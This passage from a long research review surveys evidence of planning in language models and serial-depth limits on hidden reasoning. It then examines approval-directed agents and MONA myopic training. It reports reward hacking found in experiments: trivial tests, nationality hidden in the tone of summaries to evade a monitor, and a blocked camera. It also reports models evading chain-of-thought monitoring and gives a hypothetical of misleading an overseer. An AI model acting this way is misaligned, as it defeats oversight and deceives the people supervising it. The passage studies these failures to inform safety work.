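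All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. This is the broadest evidence of backward planning in open models, although a shared topic could explain part of it. A first line about the night tends to produce a second line about stars, which may suggest "light" even if the model wasn't preparing a rhyme. Steering directions built from lines ending in "night" and "bright" could also carry a topic like this.

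Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative result in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines and, at the end of the line, changed features that represent parts of a rhyme, such as its vowel or final consonant. They turned down the features for the original sound and turned up those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly effective given that the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets without steering.

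They then removed the last word from lines written with and without steering. With the steering on, the model was equally likely to finish either version with the new rhyme. When the steering was off, it finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the earlier words, but not in a way that clearly prepared for the new rhyme.

These findings may differ because Hanna and Ameisen's test let the model read the first line, while Maar and colleagues removed it. The sound stored in the first line could outweigh weak hints in the second, but without the first line, even a weak hint could affect the result. Qwen3 may therefore prepare for its rhymes a little, but too little to matter much while it can read the first line.

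Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of the features also suggests that Qwen3 starts the second line with little planning and prepares the rhyme late. Features that detect the approaching end of the line become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, from which it retrieves the sound. When the researchers activated these features near the start of the second line, models above the smallest size rhymed more than two words early.

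Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads read the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. In four examples, copying just those heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next token.

### Planning one word ahead

The clearest backward planning in open models covers very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", and removing such features made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a".

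In a second task, small models subtracted correctly but did not use the result to choose the verb before it. When all but one of a group of dogs had left, they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues ran a related test on Gemma 3 27B. One question said that 4 of 7 keys were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone could not have caused the wrong number. But steering worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it changed the answer to 1 only 9% of the time.

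In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish planning from improvisation one token at a time. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promotes a later token and suppressing it changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met these conditions. The features that promote "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word, which suggests improvisation.

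The same model did meet the conditions in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write a command that sorts pairs by their second element. Python counts from 0, so the number 1 has to appear later in the command. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket too early, so the pairs were sorted wrongly.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model writes a formula containing a 2, and the researchers trace its plan to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the task description. That word presumably comes before "tetrahedral number", the phrase that determines the formula. In a left-to-right transformer, a feature on "find" cannot depend on later words, so this one probably has a more general function that the model also uses when writing the formula.

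### The results side by side

The table covers the rhyme experiments. Percentages from Ma and Rui are for copying every layer at the line break.

| Models | Study and method | Is the coming rhyme readable at the line break? | Does the model use it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Maar and colleagues: steering, features | yes, from a feature for "-ight" rhymes | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | Maar and colleagues: steering; Ma and Rui: probes, patching | yes | yes (67% of lines switch) |
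| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | Ma and Rui: probes, patching | yes, less strongly | no (0–1%) |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Ma and Rui: probes, patching | clearly in the largest | no (1–7%) |
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | Ma and Rui: probes, patching | clearly in the largest | no (0–2%) |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Hanna and Ameisen: features | rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line | for the rhyme, but little for the words before it |
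| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Jacopin: features; patching in Gemma only | no concentration of rhyme features | no |
| Gemma 2 2B, carrot couplet | Nainani and colleagues: features | no feature for "habit" that meets their conditions | no |

### Why the conclusions differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Jacopin tested only models below 3 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui also found almost no use of the line break at that size. But size cannot explain all of it, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not. Some unidentified difference in how Google built or trained certain Gemma models probably matters too.

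The difference between model families is unlikely to come from how they split text into tokens. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends with a comma, which Qwen and Llama combine with the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate. But the prompts that Maar and colleagues print have no comma there, and their steering at the line break still shows the same difference between families.

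The position that researchers test matters more. In April, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two small models reproduced the sharp single-token effect that Anthropic had seen in its Haiku model. But this effect occurred at the last token before the rhyme word, when the model was about to write it. In July, Jacopin corrected the paper to say that the line break has no effect in these models.

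In the September paper, even random features have their largest effect at the final token, which has the most direct route to the output. But the chosen rhyme feature raised the probability of its word in Gemma 2 2B to 48%, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.0004%. This shows that the feature can produce the word, but the result would be the same in a model that improvises.

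Steering strength is a poor explanation for the dispute over the line break. The best strength in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25, so using one strength for every model would have hidden some effects. But patching, which has no strength setting, gave Ma and Rui the same pattern as steering in the largest model of each family, and Jacopin's patching result agrees with the steering result in Gemma 2 2B.

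A plan could more easily be missed because of how the features were chosen. Anthropic's researchers found Haiku's features by tracing an output back to its causes. Jacopin had no such tool for the open feature sets, so he chose features by the words they promote. This method tends to find features that push the model to write a word immediately, which would explain why "around" came first in the line. In one small Qwen model, replacing a single feature changed the largest increase in a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the final probability was still below 1%.

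Nainani and colleagues also looked for features that promote a specific later word. Their method could miss a plan that the model stores as a sound, and the weak effect of steering toward single words suggests that smaller models store rhymes this way. Their carrot result is therefore good evidence that Gemma 2 2B had not planned the word "habit", but weaker evidence that it had no plan at all.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning when a change at the end of the first line alters both the rhyme and the words before it, and they accept the last word as the place where the plan is stored. Ma and Rui use "planning site" only for a position whose state redirects the rhyme. They do not measure backward planning, and their prompts already supply the first three words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen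 also ask whether the earlier words make the goal more likely. Qwen3 14B can therefore plan rhymes by Maar and colleagues' definition, yet lack a planning site at the line break and show little backward planning in couplets.

### What survives all four 2026 papers

All four papers are consistent with the finding that information at the end of the first line controls the rhyme in many open models. But most of these models do not depend on the line break to produce the rhyme, even when a probe can read the rhyme there. The evidence that models prepare for the rhyme in the words before it is strongest over a word or a short phrase. Over a whole line, the evidence is weaker and depends on the test.

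None of the papers fully reproduces the Claude result in an open model, which would require the model to store a specific word at the line break and write a whole line that leads up to it. Gemma 3 27B comes closest. When Maar and colleagues steered its rhyme sound from the line break, the words of the second line adapted to the new sound about as well as when the researchers steered from the last word. A stronger test would be to steer the model between several pairs of words with the same sound and similar meanings. The first line and the last word of the second line would then be removed, to check whether the remaining words favour the chosen word over its partner.

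## How much planning fits into one forward pass

Researchers have found only short plans inside trained networks. Leela's look-ahead seems to end at about the seventh move, the tree-solving transformer climbs at most five connections in a single chain, and the best evidence that open language models prepare for later text covers only a word or a short phrase. This may be partly because a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

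### Steps that have to wait for each other

*Serial depth* is the number of steps in a computation that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. For example, suppose each box in a numbered row contains the number of another box. Box 1 contains 4, box 4 contains 7, box 7 contains 2 and box 2 contains 9. The task is to start at box 1, follow the numbers, and give the number in the fourth box opened, which is 9. If each layer of a network can open one box, the first layer finds 4, the second 7, the third 2 and the fourth 9. A three-layer network that works this way fails however wide it is, because a wider layer still can't start the next lookup before the previous one finishes.

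A cleverer method uses the network's width. In the first layer, the network works out where two steps lead from every box at once. For example, two steps lead from 1 to 7, and two steps lead from 7 to 9. The second layer combines these results to find that four steps lead from 1 to 9. The reach doubles with each layer, so sixteen steps take four layers instead of sixteen. But a row twice as long still needs another layer, and the method works only because the contents of the boxes are fixed in advance. In chess, by contrast, the right third move depends on the opponent's best reply, which in turn depends on what can follow it.

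Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) proved a general limit on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. They compared transformers with circuits, in which simple gates combine the outputs of earlier gates. Under simplifying assumptions about attention, a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that such a transformer can, however long the input. If a problem needs ever deeper circuits as it grows, any such transformer will eventually fail at it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that planning is probably such a problem. They cite a 1987 result about choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. An ordinary program can solve these problems efficiently, but under widely believed conjectures no shallow circuit can.

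These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't predict that a 15-layer chess network will stop at seven moves.

### Counting operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare networks by their *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of elementary operations between two points that people can read, such as the words going in and the word coming out. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so the bound grows only 2.6 times while the parameter count grows 27 times. Each of the larger model's 62 layers accounts for roughly 190 operations, and one step of a plan could easily use up a whole layer or more.

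Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count operations slightly differently and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width and *S* the length of the text in tokens. A network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width raises this by less than 5%, to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

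By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and none that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000. Some ways of enlarging a model may reduce its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* network, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number per token.

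### How writing gets around the limit

A language model can get past the limit by writing down intermediate results, known as its *chain of thought*. In the box example, the model opens box 1 and writes "4". In the next forward pass, it reads the 4, opens box 4 and writes "7". Each pass uses the same layers, but the chain can continue for as long as the model keeps writing. If the 60-layer network writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 5.16 million operations in sequence, with a token visible to the reader at least once every 5,160 operations.

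A model cannot lengthen its chain of steps without writing, even though it can read what it stored at earlier positions, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". A state that the network computes in layer 10 is available only to later layers, even at later positions, and only a written token takes information back to the first layer. Storing a rhyme just saves the network from finding it again.

### How many steps models learn to take

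Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how much of this room models learn to use. Their puzzle is a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets a list of the connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. As in the tree puzzle, the first step depends on the far end of the branch. Xu and colleagues count a branch of *m* nodes as *m* planning steps, although the model only has to trace back *m* − 1 connections from the target. They trained each model on a single branch length and rewarded only the final answer.

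| Model | How the model learned the task | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | further training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no written reasoning | instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no written reasoning | examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous because a model passes if it does detectably better than guessing with any tested number of branches. Larger models handled many branches much better but planned only slightly deeper. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backward from the target, the models solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

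The number of layers doesn't explain these results. The small transformer failed at four steps despite having eight layers, and adding more did not help. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet the best models trained on shorter puzzles could solve some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between discovering a method and carrying it out. A network that traces two of the four steps correctly gets no more reward than one that guesses, so training can't reinforce partial progress. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to take at least 15 steps in one pass when their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones.

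Most real training is mixed in this way. Chess games contain mates in one, two and three, so Leela could have learned longer lines by extending shorter ones. Its limit may therefore come from how many layers it has. But DeepMind's small chess networks stopped improving at around sixteen layers, which suggests that something else also matters. The ceiling in the star graphs is better evidence of what models fail to discover when trained only on the final answer than of how much planning fits into one forward pass.

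### Recalling facts in sequence

Questions that combine several facts also test how many dependent steps a model can do in one forward pass, although they involve no look-ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*: which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died? The model has to recall 86 and then radon, and answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, got 31% and 7%. The extra step reduced Gemini's accuracy by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. Progress was uneven, since the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

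A model might have seen some of these combinations in its training data. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*). The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This shows that they can take two steps internally, but that the ability depends on how well they know the facts.

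Extra text can help even if it contains no reasoning. Some models do better at mathematics problems when the prompt adds filler after the problem, such as a count upward from 1, though older models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at in parallel, which would help with a method like the doubling trick, but it adds no serial depth because every position has the same number of layers. Repeating the problem also lets the network process the start of the second copy using information about how the problem ends. Part of the gain could also come from the wording of the prompt, since a model told that it has extra space to work may simply respond as if a correct answer is more likely.

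More recent evidence suggests that models' ability to reason without writing is still growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that this ability improves as a model's *perplexity* falls, meaning as it gets better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also improve it. In early December, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the same correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and urged all the leading companies to publish their figures.

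A model can get better at prediction, and solve harder problems in one forward pass, without being able to run more steps in sequence. If it has stored the answer to a common two-step question, it needs only one step to answer it, and if it recalls facts in earlier layers, it has more layers left to combine them.

### Networks that loop before answering

The limit rises if a network runs its layers several times before it produces an output, as the Sokoban agent does. In a *looped transformer*, a block of layers processes its own output a set number of times before the model writes a token. By Sheffield and colleagues' method, the total depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so running the 60-layer example twice gives a depth of 10,320.

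In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model this way. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of looping (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

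A September post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. The greater worry is that a developer can train a model with few loops and raise the number later, which is impossible with ordinary layers. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has run with 64 loops. However, according to a mostly unchecked literature summary in the post, written by a language model, larger looped models use only two to four. If that is right, looping many times may not be worth the extra compute in large models.

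*Latent reasoning*, in which the model feeds its internal state back into the first layer in place of a written word, would remove the limit almost entirely. In the 60-layer example, a thousand such steps would make a chain of 5.16 million operations, the same length as the chain that written reasoning allows, but with no intermediate text to read.

### What an overseer can read

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought for signs of intent, though they warn that this opportunity may not last. The serial limit supports their case. If a plan has more dependent steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write some of them down, or act on the first few and continue from the result. Overseers can see both the text and the actions, so they have a chance to notice more of a longer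 plan.

But the limit applies only to what a network works out while it runs. A network that has learned a multi-move pattern can find the first move of a ten-move combination in very few steps, because training has already done the rest of the work. A language model could likewise take a sensible first step in a familiar kind of long plan without representing where it leads, so an observer might see its actions without being able to tell their purpose. The limit therefore protects most against plans that are both long and new.

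Readers also may not understand a model's reasoning even when it passes through text. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. It also concluded that Astra-class models could evade monitoring when instructed to do so in tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers could eventually train a transformer to hide computation inside ordinary-looking text.

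It is also unclear how low the limit has to be. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the September post, asked experts on circuits, and they agreed that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is *very* low. Deceiving a monitor may take only a few hidden steps, and GPT-5.4 could already manage up to seven on the star graphs.

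## Designs meant to avoid consequentialist reasoning, and what amortized planning does to them

Some researchers try to design agents that have no reason to plan towards outcomes their overseers would reject, rather than relying on limits to hidden computation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed changing the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and a team at Google DeepMind proposed changing what training rewards. Neither change determines what a network computes before it answers.

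### An agent that takes the highest-rated action

Christiano describes the approval-directed agent in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital. An agent called Arthur has an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and then takes the action *a* with the highest value of

E[ Hugh's rating of *a* ],

where E stands for the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, weighted by probability. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action with the highest value of

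E[ value of the outcome of *a* ].

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur only needs to predict the ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision, use powerful computers or call on assistants. He can also rate very small decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final moves. Christiano accepts that the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both.

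In return, the designer commits to very little in advance. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does whatever Hugh would approve of, which can include changing its own design. A goal-directed system with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake and has a motive to hide it. Christiano also expects an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly and people soon notice, whereas a goal-directed agent might pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with full effort.

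The rule itself doesn't refer to outcomes, but the ratings depend on them, because Christiano tells Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. In one example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should instead give a very bad rating to crossing wrongly and only a small penalty to excessive caution. With invented ratings of −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and the detour about 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour because Hugh's ratings reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

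### Decisions inside the agent

Christiano saw that Arthur might perform a calculation *because* it helps to predict Hugh's ratings. That would be goal-directed behaviour inside an agent that looks approval-directed from outside. Christiano's answer is to apply the approval rule to internal decisions as well, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. Such an agent would not search for actions that Hugh overrates, since Hugh would not approve of the search. At the lowest level, the agent just follows instructions a programmer wrote or heuristics it learned.

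This answer works only if designers can choose the internal steps. Christiano warns in his Arbital essay that they cannot do so if they treat possible agents as black boxes and keep the ones that behave well. He thought developers were unlikely to find a whole agent this way, but more likely to find components. Training a neural network differs somewhat from a black-box search because it uses information about how each weight affects the error. But it still selects internal computations by their effect on the output, so the warning seems to apply to any network trained to predict approval.

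The essay says the most important question for further work is probably whether one can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* likewise says the biggest open question is how an AI's internal behaviour is organized.

### Rewarding each step for itself

Myopic training changes the reward instead of the decision rule. Wu and colleagues used a version of it on text, with each token as one step. Developers using it for safety would apply it to larger steps, such as a whole reply or a whole program.

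The best-developed design is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MONA*. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up. If *r_i* is the reward for step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at that step to maximize

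*r_i* + E[ *r_{i+1}* + *r_{i+2}* + … ],

leaving aside any discount for later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate, *A_i*, of how much the action improves future prospects:

*r_i* + *A_i*.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded when it passes those tests. Suppose also that thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program written for them earns 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.8 and their program earns 1.0. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because it compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.8. MONA favours the thorough tests because it compares only the first step's rewards, 0.9 and 0.8. The overseer only has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, even if it doesn't recognize them as part of a hack.

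Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present judgement, for example by making a bad action look promising. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim that MONA prevents single-step hacks, which they expect to be easier to detect than multi-step ones.

### What MONA prevented in experiments

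Two of the team's three experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one of them, the test-writing task, a second language model rated the tests for correctness. Agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed those tests but did badly on better ones the researchers had held back. MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better code, although both kinds of agent received the same feedback.

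The myopic objective may not fully explain this, because it removes a reason to choose the hack but something else still has to favour good work. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be just as correct as thorough ones, so a rater that scored only correctness would give MONA no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner, one of the paper's authors, thought that the rating model also slightly favoured comprehensive tests, but the team had not tested a rater without that bias.

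In the other language-model task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Agents with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, while a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. They had learned to encode it in the tone of the summary. In one example, the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the application sharply lowered these agents' scores. MONA agents scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

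In the third task, an agent on a small grid pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the task after one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes results the MONA team released for neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

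Those MONA agents had a perfect overseer, whose ratings came from an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one, which rated each action by the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of a hack. The best version produced no hacks, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to this short training.

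### How approval lets outcomes back in

MONA's protection depends on where the ratings come from. Farquhar and colleagues order six ways of producing them, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rules out good plans the overseer does not understand |
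| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | Identical to ordinary training |

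They tested something close to the simulator methods on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned the hack of conveying nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy acted on it, even though no reward from the agent's own later steps had reached the summary step.

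Keeping outcomes out of the ratings also limits what the agent can achieve. Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, baffled top Go players at first, so a human overseer would probably not have rated it highly beforehand. Filan replied that players began to see its point once it was on the board, though some of AI's new opening moves make sense only about ten moves later. Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers in many fields anyway, because people can recognize a good research proposal they would never have thought of. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's ratings and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

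*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for goals that concern the world at most one step ahead. Agents with such goals often accept correction and shutdown, but they perform worse, and feedback on the process of their work only partly offsets the loss.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger distinguish myopic training from *myopic cognition*, a property of how the trained agent thinks. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that nobody yet knows exactly what myopic cognition is.

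One example is a button that gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. Refusing to press it stands for deception, since a deceptive agent also gives up reward now for more later. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press, but it may refuse if it reasons that the agents in other episodes think exactly as it does, because each agent ends up with −9 if they all press and 0 if none do. In a variant, the 10-point loss falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in should refuse if it thinks the chance that it is already past that step is more than 10%.

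Both agents value only their own present reward but think about other times to work out how to get it. The horizon of an agent's goal therefore need not match the horizon of its computation. Look-ahead concerns only the computation, so an agent could have a completely myopic goal and still represent several future steps to achieve it.

### Three places to exclude consequentialist reasoning

A designer could try to exclude consequentialist reasoning from the decision rule, the training signal, or the computation inside the network. Anyone can check the decision rule by reading the program that selects actions, and the training signal by reading the code and instructions that produce the ratings. Checking the computation requires probes and interventions like those researchers used on Leela.

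Sokoban shows why the decision rule and the training signal do not determine what the network computes. Suppose an overseer rates individual pushes, giving each a 1 if the level can still be solved afterwards and a 0 if it cannot. A network learns to predict these ratings from examples in random order, and a program makes the push with the highest predicted rating. The program's rule compares ratings rather than outcomes. Training gives no reward for solving a level, and nothing that happens after a push affects its rating.

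Now consider only pushes that bring a box closer to its target, and suppose that 10% of them trap the box. A network that cannot tell which ones will do best by predicting 0.9 every time. Its average squared error is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09.

A network that represents where the box could go next, and detects whether the box has a way out, can predict 1 or 0 correctly and reduce the error to zero. Training therefore favours this network, although nobody rewarded it for planning or solving anything. A network that memorized the shapes of common dead ends could get the same low error on familiar boards. These networks fit the same decision rule and the same kind of training signal, and differ only in their internal computations.

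The tree-solving transformer is a real case of this kind. Its training only compared its answers with correct paths, but it learned to work backward from the goal. The star-graph experiments showed that a network can also fail to discover the method.

### The chess transformer as an approval-directed agent

DeepMind's chess transformer, which plays the move with the highest predicted Stockfish rating, almost exactly matches the design Christiano described, with Stockfish in Hugh's role and the network in Arthur's. Its training was also completely myopic. Ruoss and colleagues shuffled individual positions after Stockfish had rated them, so the network learned to match one rating at a time and was never rewarded for winning a game.

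Stockfish searches, so all its ratings depend on consequences. In the ordering by Farquhar and colleagues, the closest match is an overseer who plays out the rest of the game in a perfect simulator. Training a network to predict these ratings therefore rewards look-ahead, but it rewards accurate multi-move patterns just as much.

The comparison with an approval-directed agent is an analogy. Nobody has published tests for internal look-ahead in this network, and the best evidence of look-ahead comes from a different network, Leela. The analogy is weaker when the overseer is human. Stockfish scores moves only by how much they help it win, but a person might rate an action by whether it is honest or follows an instruction, and a network could predict many such ratings without look-ahead.

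A human overseer who never considered the future would be little help on long tasks. MONA's agents get their foresight from the overseer's estimates of what will help later, and Christiano asks his overseer, Hugh, to judge consequences. The more foresight the ratings contain, the more a network can improve its ratings by reproducing that foresight internally. Designers can avoid this pressure by rating actions only on whether they follow rules, but then they lose most of the guidance that made far-sighted approval attractive.

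### Why look-ahead might be harmless

MONA's designers can accept all of this. In a blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that an agent may plan without doing so explicitly, as language models do when they write whole paragraphs by imitating people who planned. They distinguish between foresight that an agent gets from its reward and foresight that it gets from optimization over later rewards. They aim to make the agent's foresight follow the overseer's judgement, not to remove foresight.

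On this view, it matters how the agent uses its look-ahead. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. Its overseers scan outgoing code for anything malicious. With ordinary training, the agent could learn to compress the code so that it passes the scan, because training would reward the resulting profits. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseers think it is a good idea. The agent may be able to foresee that compression would defeat the scan, but training gives it no reason to act on that knowledge.

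Look-ahead could even make an approval-directed agent safer. Arthur's rule refers to the rating Hugh would give after long thought, during which Hugh might discover that a profitable plan harms someone. An agent that can foresee the harm will predict the low rating and reject the plan, while one that relies on surface features may go ahead with it.

This reply is strong because look-ahead doesn't make an agent more dangerous if the agent uses it only to predict a reliable overseer's ratings. The remaining risk is in cases where the overseer would give a different rating with full understanding.

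### When the rating and the overseer's interest part

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how better prediction can correct one kind of mistake and introduce another:

| Plan | Overseer's rating | Rating with full understanding | Predicted without look-ahead | Predicted with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Profitable plan with a harm the overseer would spot | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
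| Plan that wins approval by misleading the overseer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Without look-ahead, the agent chooses the harmful but profitable plan. With look-ahead, it rejects that plan but correctly predicts that the misleading plan will succeed, so it chooses the misleading plan. If that plan were not available, it would choose the ordinary one.

Filan put several such cases to Lindner, including one from Richard Ngo, who criticized myopic training in 2020. An agent is writing a book, and the overseer approves the opening paragraph because they imagine the finished book selling well. They don't realize that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that the best possible policy under MONA could behave like this, but thought training was unlikely to reach it. Training changes an agent in small steps, and the early steps towards a hack usually look odd to an overseer and earn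 less approval than ordinary work.

Filan then described a case in which the small steps do lead to a hack. An agent that designs chemicals happens to make one that slightly lifts the overseer's mood. The overseer imagines taking it and feeling pleased, so approves it, and each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner accepted the logic but questioned how often a locally approved step would also help set up a hack, and traced the problem to outcomes influencing the overseer's approval.

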